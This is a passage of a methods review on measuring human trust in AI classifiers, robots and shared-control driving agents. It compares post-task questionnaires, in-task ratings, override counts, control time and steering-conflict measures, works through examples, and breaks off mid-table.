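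A larger study gives weaker support than its main result suggests. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people watched an AI system classify 14 images for a military or a social media task. Most participants saw it make one error, either severe or mild, on the first image, the last image or one in between. They rated their trust once, at the end, on a five-point scale. Trust was lowest after a severe error on the last image, at 2.72, compared with 3.35 after a mild error on that image.

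In the social media task, no comparison between individual conditions was significant. In the military task, every significant comparison was between the late severe error and either a mild error or no error. None of these compared a severe error at the start with the same error at the end, which would have isolated the effect of timing. Timing had a significant overall effect, but it was only barely significant when Freel and colleagues excluded the groups that saw no error (p = 0.047).

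The evidence on primacy is divided. Freel and colleagues cite an experiment by Rossi and colleagues in which severe errors at the beginning damaged trust in a robot more than those at the end. Luebbers and colleagues mention a study in which people watched an ultimate Frisbee player's skills in ascending or descending order. Early skills weighed more when people gave one judgement at the end, but not when they judged each skill in turn. Researchers therefore can't correct a post-task score by assuming that every participant gives more weight to the end of the task.

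Evidence for the peak-end effect comes mostly from memory research outside the study of trust. People tend to judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its last one, and patients rated a colonoscopy as less painful overall when it ended gently. The experiment with the robot arm can't separate the peak-end effect from recency, because all three orders contained the same two failures. A direct test would vary how bad the worst moment was while keeping the ending the same. Freel and colleagues came close with their severe and mild errors on the first image, but that comparison is also not among their significant results.

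Recent events can also affect trust itself, not only how people remember it. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024), 80 people judged an agent during a series of trials, and the order of its good and bad performances still affected their trust. If trust depends heavily on recent events, a survey may measure a person's trust at the end of the run quite accurately, but it would be a mistake to report that score as her trust during the run.

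### Knowing how the run turned out

A driver who answers a questionnaire after the run knows whether it went well, which she didn't know while driving. Research on judgement has found that people judge the same decision more harshly when they know it turned out badly. By analogy, a driver who trusted the system for nineteen minutes and then scraped a barrier might remember having been uneasy all along.

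None of the trust experiments described here directly tests whether learning the result changes people's memory of their earlier trust. The slalom experiment of 2012 comes closest, since participants heard a running total of their errors and penalties before they filled in the survey. Their trust was more closely tied to their own actions than to the robot's performance, which suggests that people's feelings about how they did can affect their opinion of the machine. But it doesn't show that their memory of earlier trust changed. When a failure comes last and also spoils the run, recency and knowledge of the outcome predict the same low trust score.

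A researcher could separate them fairly easily. Every participant would complete the same run, but half would learn their final score before the questionnaire and half afterwards. Any consistent difference in trust between the two groups would come from knowing the score.

### Finding the cause, and acting on it

A single score at the end also can't connect a change in trust to the event that caused it. Participants can say what bothered them, and many of Freel's mentioned the classifier's one error, but that is easy when there is only one error in fourteen images. After twenty minutes of steering against a machine, a driver will probably mention the few moments she remembers, so the problems of memory apply here too.

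Even a complete record of the run may not show why each mode switch happened. Kaniarasu and colleagues counted 400 mode switches, and only 39 followed a warning about a wrong turn. The other 361 may have had many causes, including boredom and a difficult stretch of the course. But a researcher who knows the time of each switch can at least look at what the robot was doing just before it.

The same problem arises on a larger scale when one survey covers several tasks. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people solve two puzzles with a talking robot, whose answers they needed only for the first. A 21-item questionnaire at the end showed higher trust in a robot that offered help and encouragement than in one that mostly waited for questions. The total score can't show whether this difference arose when people depended on the robot or when they could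 ignore it.

The survey score also comes too late for the agent to adapt during the run, though it could help decide how much control to give the agent at the start of the next one.

### The case for keeping the survey

Studies from 2026 still rely on post-task questionnaires. Belsare and colleagues used one after each condition of their robot-arm experiment, and Heron and Lau measured trust only with questionnaires of this kind. Heron and Lau acknowledge that these give a valuable overall assessment but little insight into how trust breaks down and recovers during an interaction.

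Surveys are still worth keeping, partly because people can only complete a long, validated scale during a pause. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) describes a multi-item survey given at several stages of an experiment, including after the robot had failed and apologised. In a task where the robot gathered information, the separate scores showed that people still found it pleasant after the apology but remained unsure about its reliability.

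A survey after the task also avoids interrupting it. In the 2013 slalom experiment, answering questions about trust was one of the operator's secondary tasks, along with positioning a camera. Operators who must stop to think about their trust may steer differently or notice faults they would otherwise have missed. A questionnaire after the last run can't affect behaviour the researcher has already recorded, although one between runs may affect behaviour in the next.

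Finally, a researcher who wants to predict future use may need the biased memory. When Bea decides tomorrow whether to switch on lane-keeping, she will go by what she remembers, not by the average of her ten trust levels. If the last few minutes dominate her memory, they will probably dominate her choice too, and her answer of 4 after the drive may predict that choice better than the true average of 5.5.

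The purpose of the study should also decide how a run ends. Luebbers and colleagues advise researchers to continue the run for a while after a failure, so that an unusual ending doesn't dominate the ratings. This is sensible for a study of people's overall impression of a robot. But it also gives trust time to recover, which could hide the loss of trust in a study of how the failure affected it.

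It helps if the question states the period it covers, such as "right now" or "over the whole drive". Researchers can also check which period their survey scores reflect. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), participants rated their trust on a slider after searching each site and answered Muir's nine-question trust survey after the whole mission. With data like these, researchers can correlate the survey score with the last slider rating and with the average of all the slider ratings. If the score correlates much more strongly with the last rating, they should report it as trust at the end of the mission.

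## Asking about trust while the task runs

To find out when a person's trust fell, a researcher has to ask during the run, but answering takes attention away from steering. The five main procedures differ in how much they interrupt the task and in who decides when the person rates their trust.

| Procedure | What the researcher records | How often | What the person gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire in a pause | A score from several items | After each round or event | The task itself, until she has finished answering |
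| Single question at set times | One number | From every few seconds to every few minutes | A glance or a spoken answer, and some thought |
| "Up, down or unchanged" | The direction of change since her last answer | At a cue, or when she notices a change | A button press |
| Rating at will | A number, and the time she chose to give it | As often as she likes | A hand and a glance, at a moment that suits her |
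| Continuous hand control | The position of a lever or slider | Many times a second | One hand for the whole run |

The procedures at the top interrupt the task most. A hand control for reporting trust doesn't stop the task, but it occupies one hand throughout. For someone steering a robot arm with two joysticks, a short pause may be less disruptive.

### A questionnaire in a pause

A pause gives the person time for a long scale, and she can answer it with her hands off the controls. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* built its experiment around such pauses. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that delivered foam bricks in one task and counted bricks in the other. In each task the robot succeeded, then failed, then apologised with a sad face. The researchers used Schaefer's 14-item scale to follow trust across these events. The delivery task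 had five measurement points, including one before the start and one after a short time for reflection. These were the average trust scores out of 100:

| Measurement point | Delivering bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | 65.3 | |
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After reflection | 65.2 | 61.0 |

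A single survey at the end of the delivery task would have given a score of 65.2, almost exactly the starting level, and missed both the rise of 11 points and the fall of nearly 20. The separate items also show which beliefs changed. After the failed delivery, the score for "meets the needs of task" fell from 86 to 41. After the apology, scores for friendliness and communication recovered to the high 70s, but scores for competence only reached the low 60s.

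Participants regained 44 percent of their lost trust in the delivery task and 38 percent in the counting task, but all of them received an apology, so the design can't show how much of that recovery the apology caused. The results also don't include significance tests for these changes. The answer options are coarse, each covering about 20 percentage points, and the printed questionnaire lists "acts responsibly" twice, which gives that item double weight in any total.

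Participants also said after each task whether they would give the robot another chance. The share who said yes fell from 90 percent after one failure to 63 percent after two, although average trust at the end of the two tasks differed by only 4.2 points. Some people may stop using a robot when their trust falls below a threshold, and a small drop in the average could put several of them below it. A yes-or-no question about further use takes a few seconds and is worth adding to any pause.

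Even frequent questionnaires can miss brief changes in trust. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, had 60 people play the video game Snake while monitoring a small robot as it crossed a map. After each crossing, which took about a minute, participants answered 15 rating questions. Their answers showed no difference in trust between crossings with and without an error. But during the crossings, they pressed the game's keys more slowly around the time of an error, which Rosenthal and Carter interpret as a loss of trust that the questionnaire missed.

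That interpretation is plausible but not certain. Participants had to press a separate button to report each error, so they had a reason to look away from the game whatever they thought of the robot. They also believed they were seeing a different robot each time, so their trust had little chance to grow or decline.

### A single question at set times

A person can answer a single question without stopping the task. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017) describes an experiment in which an operator gave feedback about trust every twenty seconds while steering a robot along a path, avoiding obstacles and responding to secondary tasks. At that rate, a driver would answer 60 times in twenty minutes. If each answer took three seconds, the driver would spend 15 percent of the drive answering, and a car at 120 km/h would travel 100 metres during each answer.

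If the question and answer are spoken, the driver can keep her hands on the wheel and her eyes on the road, although she still has to think about her answer. An on-screen slider requires a hand and a glance. In both cases, the software should log when the question is asked and when it is answered, because a busy driver will answer late and her answer may reflect something that happened after the question.

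Questions at fixed intervals can miss an event. If the system pulls toward an exit just after one question and the driver has calmed down fifteen seconds later, her next answer may be the same as her last. Linking the questions to events avoids this. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), participants rated their trust and the reliability of an automated car after each intersection, and could press the space bar whenever they wanted to take over. Walker and colleagues recommend identifying in advance when trust might change and planning the ratings around those moments. Some questions should still follow uneventful stretches, or participants will learn that a question means something has gone wrong.

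Collecting a rating after every trial also lets researchers study how a single success or failure changes trust. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) collected ratings over 40 trials, partly to test whether a success by the automation raises trust more when the person has failed at the same task. Ratings after the fortieth trial still depended on how reliable the automation had been, as did scores on the Jian checklist after the experiment, so repeating the question had evidently not made the answers meaningless.

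### Up, down or unchanged

The quickest method is to ask only about the direction of change. Kohn and colleagues call this dynamic reporting of trust. The person indicates whether her trust has increased, decreased or stayed the same since her last answer. A driver could do this with three buttons on the steering wheel, without looking away from the road or letting go of the wheel.

These answers don't show how much trust the person started with or how much it changed each time. A researcher can turn them into a curve by adding 1 for each "up" and subtracting 1 for each "down", but the curve may be badly wrong. Suppose a driver's trust falls from 6 to 3 after a fault, then rises to 4 and to 5. She presses "down", "up" and "up", so the curve ends one point above its start, although her trust is still one point below where it began. A missed press also shifts every later value.

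Full ratings at the start and end of the run would show that the curve was wrong, but not which button presses caused the error. The buttons are therefore better for finding when trust changed than for measuring how much it changed.

### A rating whenever the person likes

If people can rate their trust whenever they like, they can avoid answering at a difficult moment. It also seems reasonable to expect a rating soon after trust changes, which would help the researcher find the cause. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (Dekarske, Bales and colleagues, 2024) tested what determines when people give these ratings.

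The 65 participants, who were 19.7 years old on average, told a simulated robot arm on a space station which coloured cube to pick up and where on a rack to put it. The arm ran one of two "algorithms", and the screen always showed which one. Gamma placed every cube correctly, and Echo put half of them in the wrong position. Each person was to complete ten trials of four grasps, with the algorithm chosen at random for each trial. An optional trust slider below the video ran from 0 to 100 and stayed wherever the participant had left it.

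People rated their trust during 556 of 2,061 grasps, or 27 percent. The ratings made sense. On average, people lowered the slider by 14.7 points when they used it with Echo and raised it by 16.3 with Gamma. But most ratings came during the last grasp of a trial, when there was no next grasp to attend to. During the first three grasps, the number of ratings fell sharply about ten seconds after the arm placed the cube, because the next grasp was starting.

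Dekarske and colleagues analysed the timing with a survival model, a method that researchers originally developed to study how long patients live. Here the event is a rating, and the model estimates the rate at which people who haven't yet rated a grasp do so at each moment:

rate = baseline × exp(b × success + c × trust + d × placed).

"Placed" is 0 while the arm is moving the cube and 1 once the cube is on the rack. For the first three grasps, d was 1.97, so placing the cube multiplied the rate at which participants gave ratings by exp(1.97), or about 7. For the last grasp, d was 2.34, which multiplied the rate by about 10. Success multiplied it by only 1.16 and 1.07, and neither effect was clearly different from no effect. The coefficient for trust rounded to zero. It probably measures the effect of a one-point change on the slider, so trust could have a modest effect across the whole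 slider, but this would still be far smaller than the effect of placing the cube.

The timing of ratings therefore depended much more on task progress than on trust. This applies only to timing within a grasp, because the model left out the grasps that nobody rated. Trust may still affect whether a person rates at all. In a survey afterwards, 85 percent of answers about what had changed people's trust mentioned accuracy or the placement of cubes. Participants thus based their ratings on the robot's performance, but tended to wait until they had seen the result and had a free moment.

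Freely timed ratings therefore over-represent moments when a result has just become visible and the person has nothing urgent to do. This bias is probably worse under shared control, since Dekarske's participants only gave commands and watched, while a driver who is struggling with the wheel has no free hand to move a slider. Suppose her trust is 6 during eight calm minutes and 2 during two minutes of struggle. If she gives ratings only during the calm minutes, they average 6, but her average trust over the ten minutes is 5.2. A worse agent causes more struggle, so the ratings miss more of the low trust it produces.

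A slider that hasn't moved is hard to interpret. The driver's trust may not have changed, or she may have been too busy to report a change or forgotten about the slider. Dekarske and colleagues suggest that resetting the slider and prompting people would produce more ratings but draw their attention to it. A compromise is to let people move the slider when they choose and to ask them a few spoken questions at random times. If the spoken answers are consistently lower than the slider's position at those times, the slider is missing periods of low trust. Researchers should also average each person's ratings before averaging across people, or those who rate most often will dominate the result.

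### A continuous hand control

With a continuous control, the person keeps a lever or slider at the position that matches her current trust. The recording has no gaps, and she doesn't have to wait for a question. Walker and colleagues list handset controls of this kind among the self-report measures for automated driving.

At ten readings a second, a twenty-minute drive produces 12,000 values, but most of them repeat the lever's last position rather than record a new judgement. A motionless lever is as ambiguous as an untouched slider, and the lever will lag behind the participant's trust whenever steering takes priority. The method suits a passenger in an automated car better than a driver who shares the wheel. It makes sense in a study of shared control only if the steering needs one hand and the researcher has checked in a pilot that people keep moving the lever when the driving gets difficult.

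### The area under the trust curve

Repeated trust ratings form a curve over time, which researchers often want to reduce to one number per person. Kohn and colleagues discuss a proposal to use the area under this curve. Rosenthal and Carter trace the measure to a 2012 paper by Desai and colleagues.

The simplest way to calculate the area is the trapezoid rule. For each pair of neighbouring ratings, the researcher multiplies their average by the time between them, and then adds up the results. Suppose Cleo and Dana each drive for ten minutes and rate their trust every two minutes:

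| Minute | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Dana | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Cleo's first two ratings average 4.5, which multiplied by two minutes gives an area of 9. Her remaining intervals give 7, 10, 12 and 12, for a total area of 50. Dana's intervals give 12, 12, 9, 7 and 10, which also total 50. Dividing by the ten minutes gives both drivers an average trust of 5, the same as a third driver who answered 5 every time. If either had stayed at 6 throughout, her area would have been 60.

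The area therefore shows that Cleo and Dana lost some trust, which a question at the end would have missed because both finished at 6. But it doesn't show when they lost it, or whether the loss was deep and short or shallow and long. It also gives the first and last ratings only half the weight of the others. Ana and Bea, the two drivers in the previous section, both averaged 5.5, but their areas are 96 and 100 because Bea's low final rating counts only half. However, the trapezoid rule accounts well for uneven gaps between ratings, which would distort a plain average.

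Two further measures describe the drop. Its size is the last rating before the fault minus the lowest rating after it, which is 3 points for both drivers. Using the highest and lowest ratings of the whole run would exaggerate the drop, because random error alone would make them differ. The recovery time runs from the fault to the first rating back at the earlier level, or within a point of it. If the faults were logged at minute 1 for Cleo and minute 5 for Dana, each driver took between three and five minutes to recover. The recovery can't be timed more exactly because the drivers gave ratings only every two minutes.

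Some people will not have recovered by the end of the run. Their recovery times are unknown but longer than the time left, and excluding these people would make recovery look faster than it was. The survival methods that Dekarske and colleagues used can handle these incomplete times.

Comparing the trust curve with the agent's reliability takes similar care, even when both are on a scale from 0 to 100. If a system works perfectly for half the drive and fails for the other half, and a driver rates their trust in it at 50 throughout, the areas under the two curves are equal. But the average absolute gap between the curves is 50 points.

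### Whether asking changes the answer

All these procedures can cause reactivity, meaning that measuring trust changes it or changes behaviour. Kohn and colleagues warn that interrupting a task to give a scale can alter the task and worsen performance. A driver who glances at a slider may drift toward the lane marking, feel the system correct her and regard the correction as an override or a fault.

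A driver who has to rate her trust every twenty seconds may also start looking for mistakes, and so become more cautious than an ordinary driver. Questions can reveal the study's purpose too. Participants who answer a trust questionnaire right after a robot apologises can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. One of Dekarske's participants treated the trust slider as part of the task, moving it to see how it would affect the robot.

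Earlier answers can also influence later ones. If the slider still shows a driver's previous answer of 6, she may move it only to 5 when she would have answered 4 on a blank scale. Hiding the previous answer reduces this anchoring, although she may still remember it. To measure the effect, a researcher could start the slider at a random position before each question and check whether the answers shift toward that position.

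Asking people a question can change their later behaviour, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to test whether assessing trust affects people's reliance on an AI. Participants judged patterns in images called Kandinsky Figures with an AI's support, a task closer to taking advice than to sharing control. A trust question between two such decisions doesn't compete with steering, so the experiment can't show how much a question disturbs a driver.

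The most direct way to test whether questions during the run affect shared control is to include a group that gets none. The researcher assigns people to the two groups at random, keeps everything else the same and gives both groups the same questionnaire at the end. She can then compare their overrides, control time, task performance and final trust. If the group with questions overrides the agent more, the questions probably made people more watchful or disturbed their steering.

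A third group can help separate these explanations. At the same moments, its members answer an equally long question about something irrelevant, such as the temperature in the car. If they behave like the people who rated their trust, the interruption is probably the cause. If they behave like the people who had no questions, thinking about trust is the more likely cause.

A study with a small control group can easily miss reactivity. Suppose each group has 20 drivers who override the system an average of about 8 times each, with a standard deviation of 4. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the groups extends about 2.6 overrides in each direction. Even if the groups had identical averages, the questions could have changed the number of overrides by almost a third. With 80 drivers in each group, the margin shrinks to about 1.2. Few laboratories can afford that many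 drivers for every experiment, so it may be more practical to test a rating procedure once in a large sample and use it unchanged in later studies with similar tasks.

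## Recording overrides and time in control

Software can log how a person uses the controls without interrupting the task to ask her for ratings. The log records reliance rather than trust, and a researcher has to make several decisions before calculating a number from it.

### One minute of steering

Suppose Emma is helping an automated agent steer a delivery robot through hospital corridors. She can push a joystick at any time to blend her command with the agent's, or press a button to switch the agent off and steer alone. The robot reaches six junctions, one every ten seconds, and the agent turns the wrong way at three of them.

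| Second | Agent | Emma |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Turns correctly | |
| 15 | Starts a wrong turn | |
| 17 to 20 | Continues the turn | Pushes the stick 120 degrees away from the agent's direction |
| 25 | Starts a wrong turn, which leads to a detour | |
| 27.0 to 27.2 | Continues the turn | Brushes against the stick |
| 35 | Turns correctly | |
| 36 to 38 | Continues the turn | Pushes the stick 60 degrees away from the agent's direction |
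| 45 | Starts a wrong turn | |
| 46 to 47 | Continues the turn | Pushes the stick in the opposite direction |
| 47 to 53 | Off | Steers alone, then switches the agent on and lets go |
| 55 | Turns correctly | |

A researcher can calculate seven common measures from this log. The values below leave out the brush against the stick.

| Measure | Formula | Emma's value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of control time | Seconds she steers / seconds in the run | 12 / 60 = 20 percent |
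| Overrides per opportunity | Overrides / junctions | 3 / 6 = 0.5 |
| Delay before an override | Start of override − start of agent's error | 2 s and 1 s, mean 1.5 s |
| Length of an override | End of override − start of override | 3, 2 and 7 s, mean 4 s |
| Disagreement | 1 − average cosine of the angle between the two commands | 1.25 |
| Mode switches | Changes of mode / minutes | 2 per minute |
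| Time alone | Seconds without her input / number of gaps | 48 / 4 = 12 s |

The average delay understates how slowly Emma responded to errors because it omits the one at 25 seconds. She let at least ten seconds pass after that error and never corrected it. The survival methods that Dekarske and colleagues used for trust ratings can include such a case as "longer than ten seconds".

Disagreement is 1 minus the average cosine of the angle between the person's and the agent's commands. It is 0 when the commands point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) uses this formula to compare ways of helping a person steer a robot. Emma and the agent steered together for six seconds, with a cosine of −0.5 for three seconds, 0.5 for two seconds and −1 for one second. The average is −0.25,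 so their disagreement is 1.25.

If the researcher treats Emma's silence as full agreement, the average also includes 48 seconds with a cosine of 1, and the disagreement falls to 0.14. A paper that reports disagreement therefore has to state which moments it covers. The formula ignores how hard someone pushes, so a light push in the wrong direction scores as high as a hard one.

### How long the person leaves the agent alone

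Emma's four gaps without input lasted 17, 16, 8 and 7 seconds, and the last was still going when the run ended. Researchers often discuss such gaps as neglect tolerance, but that term originally described the robot. Rosenthal and Carter trace it to Goodrich and Olsen (2003), who defined neglect time as the average time a robot can work without human intervention before its performance drops below a set level. Neglect time in this sense is part of the agent's trustworthiness. Reliance is how long a person actually leaves the robot alone, and comparing it with neglect time is one way to study calibration. The agent in Emma's log made its errors after intervals of 15, 10 and 20 seconds, while she left it alone for 12 seconds on average.

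During a gap in the joystick log, a participant may still be watching the robot, ready to take over. To detect such watching, Rosenthal and Carter used a video game as a side task and counted key presses in the ten seconds before and after each moment when the robot might make an error. People who had been told which squares the robot would avoid pressed more keys around these moments in the first two crossings than in the third. Rosenthal and Carter took this to mean that the explanation let people pay less attention to the robot while it was still unfamiliar. A side task can thus reveal watching that the joystick log doesn't record, but it also adds workload, which could itself make people rely on the agent more.

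### What counts as an override

The broadest definition of an override is any input. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets rules for driver assistance systems, defines driver override as any action by which the driver temporarily intervenes through the brake, transmission, accelerator or steering. The definition has no minimum force or duration. This suits a rule about the driver's ability to intervene, but a researcher who used it would count even the slightest steering movement as an override.

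*Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024) also counts any input. Its software checked every 0.02 seconds whether the person was pressing the joystick, so a one-second press adds 50 to the count. The paper interprets fewer inputs as more reliance on the robot. By this method, Emma's 12.2 seconds on the stick, including the brush, count as 610 inputs. The count is a sound measure of control time, but readers could easily mistake "inputs" for separate decisions.

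A stricter definition requires the input to stay above a threshold for a minimum time. Suppose Fiona steers the same robot through the same six junctions. She keeps her hand on the stick, which registers seven touches of about 0.3 seconds each. She also pushes hard once, for two seconds, after the wrong turn at 15 seconds.

| Definition of an override | Emma | Fiona |
|---|---|---|
| Any input | 4 | 8 |
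| More than 20 percent of the stick's travel for at least half a second | 3 | 1 |

Fiona overrides the agent twice as often as Emma under the first definition and a third as often under the second. Which of them appears to rely on the agent more therefore depends on which definition the analysis software is set to use.

Under the any-input definition, Emma's brush against the stick would also look like a prompt response to the agent's second wrong turn, which happened just before it and which she may not have noticed. The brush would also split one of her gaps in two and reduce her average time alone from 12 seconds to 9.6.

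The second definition is usually better, but a threshold can remove real corrections as well as noise, because a skilled operator may need only a gentle nudge. The half-second rule also makes the start of an override ambiguous, since the software can't confirm an override until half a second after the push began. Researchers should treat the beginning of the push as the start of the override when they calculate delays, or every delay will be half a second too long.

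To choose the threshold, the researcher can record people resting a hand on the stick while the agent drives an easy stretch, then set it just above nearly all of those readings before looking at the main results. She also needs a rule for joining pushes separated by a brief pause, such as counting any two less than a second apart as one override. Repeating the analysis with a lower and a higher threshold will show whether the conclusion still holds.

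### What to divide by

Overrides per minute are easy to calculate, but they depend heavily on how often the agent gives the person something to correct. Suppose Emma spends ten minutes with each of two agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors | 2 | 10 |
| Emma's overrides | 4 | 10 |
| Overrides per minute | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Overrides per error | 2 | 1 |

Emma seems to rely less on agent B if the researcher counts overrides per minute, but less on agent A if the researcher counts them per error. Overrides per minute measure how often she intervenes. Overrides per error are a better starting point for judging whether her reliance suits the agent's ability, although at least two of her four overrides of agent A came when it had made no new error. The researcher needs the two-by-two table at the end of this section to separate overrides that followed a new error from those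 that didn't.

An override rate can be misleadingly low if the agent changes its directions after each override. In *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation*, Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues (2013) had 12 people drive a robot through an arrow maze while its screen displayed recommended directions. Participants ignored 38 of 514 directions, or about 7 percent. Mason and colleagues point out that their procedure made this rate low. Whenever someone left the recommended route, the robot's directions changed to suit the new position, so one decision to reject a whole route could count as a single refusal followed by many acts of compliance. The robot gave advice rather than sharing control, but counting opportunities to override can have the same problem in shared control.

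Control time needs a different comparison, because people differ in how much steering a task takes them. The remedy is to have each person do the task alone as well:

relative control time = seconds she steers with the agent / seconds she steers when working alone.

If Emma has to steer for 40 seconds to complete the route alone, her 12 seconds with the agent are 30 percent of that time. A less skilled operator might steer for 60 seconds alone and 15 seconds with the agent, which is 25 percent. She steers for longer than Emma but hands over a larger share of her usual steering.

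Studies often already collect the necessary data. In *A review of shared control in automated vehicles*, manual driving made up 29 percent of the baselines that studies used. Because people improve with practice, if everyone drives alone first, the solo time will be too long and the relative control time too low. Half of the participants should therefore start with the agent.

### Conflict between the inputs in blended control

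With takeover at will, an override begins when the person touches the controls. Blended control often has no such moment, because a driver's hands rest on the wheel all the time and she makes small corrections out of habit. When the motor turns the wheel, the weight and stiffness of her arms resist it even if she doesn't mean to. A sensor on the steering column measures this resistance as torque, as it would if she mildly objected to the motor's steering.

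In some systems, an override does not produce a switch-off that could be recorded instead. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* (Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which the driver can intervene without deactivating the automation. In other systems, the share of time a person spends in control is almost useless as a measure of trust. The robot arm in *A Reactive performance-based Shared Control Framework for Assistive Robotic Manipulators* (2023) moves only while the person gives a command, so people should be steering close to 100 percent of the time whether they trust it or not.

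Researchers therefore measure how far the two inputs conflict. In a car, *Human-Machine Shared Driving Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles Using Level of Cooperativeness* multiplies the two torques on the wheel:

conflict = automation torque × driver torque.

If torque to the left is positive and torque to the right is negative, the product of the driver's torque and the motor's torque is negative whenever they push in opposite directions. The size of the product depends on both torques, so the same value can reflect different amounts of resistance from the driver. For example, the product is −3 if the motor applies 2 newton metres to the left and the driver applies 1.5 to the right, but also if the motor applies 6 and the driver only 0.5. For studying reliance, it is more informative to use the sign of the product to find moments of opposition, then report the driver's own torque and how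 long the opposition lasted.

Even then, a driver can oppose the automation for different reasons. *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) simulates two kinds of conflict. In one, the driver and the automation plan different manoeuvres, while in the other, both plan to overtake but follow different paths. A driver who only wants more room when passing a truck may push against the wheel while fully accepting the system's decision to overtake.

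Torque also depends on the controller. In *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020), the guidance system used sensors on the driver's forearm to adjust its authority. Drivers applied less torque under one of the two adaptive settings, but the motor was also behaving differently, so the reduction is hard to attribute to trust. Joystick input can depend on the controller too. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) notes that when a robot assigns high confidence to the wrong goal, the user has to exaggerate her command to overcome it.

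A driver may also stop resisting for reasons unrelated to trust. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) reports a simulator study in which 18 people made double lane changes, while attentive and while distracted, with no guidance, fixed guidance or adaptive guidance. Distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the wheel under fixed guidance, which also made their lane changes shorter. The low conflict recorded for such a driver could easily be mistaken for trust.

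Perhaps because of such problems, interaction between driver and automation was the least studied of the four kinds of objective measure in *A review of shared control in automated vehicles*. The review found little consensus about which variables best describe this interaction. Different studies used driver torque to measure steering activity, interaction or workload.

For robot arms there is better evidence about what conflict feels like to the person. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide an arm toward objects with a joystick. The agent's share of the command was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and participants didn't know which. They then rated their sense of agency, meaning the feeling that they were causing the movement, on a five-point scale. The log measure was the angle between the person's command and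 the command the arm carried out:

angle = arctan2(|executed × human|, executed · human).

The first term in the brackets is the magnitude of the cross product of the two commands, and the second is their dot product. Together they determine an angle between 0 and 180 degrees. Larger average angles mostly coincided with agency ratings below the midpoint of 3, and Collier and colleagues propose the angle as a running proxy for one component of the sense of agency.

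The agent's share could explain much of that relationship, because it affects the angle directly. Suppose a person and an agent give equally strong commands 120 degrees apart. With equal shares, the executed command differs from the person's by 60 degrees. If the agent's share is 0.25, the difference is only 19 degrees, although their disagreement is unchanged. Participants also felt less agency when the agent's share was higher, so the angle and the ratings could be correlated only because both depend on the share. Testing the proxy would require holding the share constant and checking whether larger angles still predicted lower ratings. Collier and colleagues also didn't measure trust, which can differ from felt agency. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) describes a user who sometimes pushed against the robot's assistance but still finished the task faster with it.

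The angle between the human's command and the agent's command is a better measure of disagreement than an angle measured against the executed command. Researchers should log all three commands and the agent's share of control at each moment, because they can't reconstruct these values from the robot's path.

### Mode switches as a sign of lost trust

A mode switch leaves a clear timestamp, but people may not bother to switch. In a second part of their experiment, Collier and colleagues gave participants a dial for setting the agent's share of control at any time. In 66.7 percent of 192 trials, participants did not change the setting during the trial, and only 15.6 percent of trials included a change large enough for people to notice. The average share was at or near 0.5, the dial's starting position, in 53.6 percent of trials. Collier and colleagues suspect that using the dial took too much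 mental effort. A person who never switches may therefore be content with the agent or too busy to change anything.

Kaniarasu and colleagues looked for more specific signs in the slalom-robot data, because they wanted measures that a robot could track without a survey. Most of the 400 mode switches did not follow a warning about a wrong turn, so they concentrated on those that did. They left out cases where the person had made another turn in the meantime, and examined two candidates:

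- **Time between events**, which for a switch is the time since the most recent warning.
- **Number of prior warnings**, which is how many warnings the person has heard since her last switch.

If a voice had announced each wrong turn in Emma's log as it began, she would have switched the agent off after three warnings, two seconds after the last one. Her earlier pushes on the joystick would not have reset the warning count, because they did not change the mode.

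Kaniarasu and colleagues consider both measures promising, but the evidence for the number of prior warnings is stronger. It correlated at −0.40 with trust on the survey after the run. It also correlated at 0.475 with the time between events, so people who had let more warnings pass tended to respond more slowly to the latest one. Kaniarasu and colleagues reported no significant correlation between the time between events and trust. The main argument for using that measure is that someone who has stopped believing in the system would plausibly respond slowly to repeated alarms.

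People who accumulated more warnings before switching trusted the robot less. This is surprising, because one might expect a distrustful person to switch after the first warning and a trusting person to wait. But every warning also announced an error, so the count partly measures how much failure a person had witnessed. It may reflect the cause of their distrust more than their reaction to it.

People with more prior warnings also spent more of the run in autonomous mode, with a correlation of 0.42. Anyone who judged trust by time in autonomous mode might have mistaken these people for the most trusting. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that they couldn't tell the robot's failures from their own and settled for the easier mode, but the data can't confirm this. The analysis rests on fewer than 40 switches. Both measures also require a system that can detect and announce its own errors. The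 measures are reasonable candidates for a new experiment, but too weakly tested to replace a trust rating.

### Correct and incorrect overrides

A count of overrides treats rescuing the robot and spoiling a good turn as the same act. Sorting the junctions by what the agent did and what the person did separates them. These are Emma's results under the stricter definition, with Fiona's in brackets:

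| | Person intervened | Person did not intervene |
|---|---|---|
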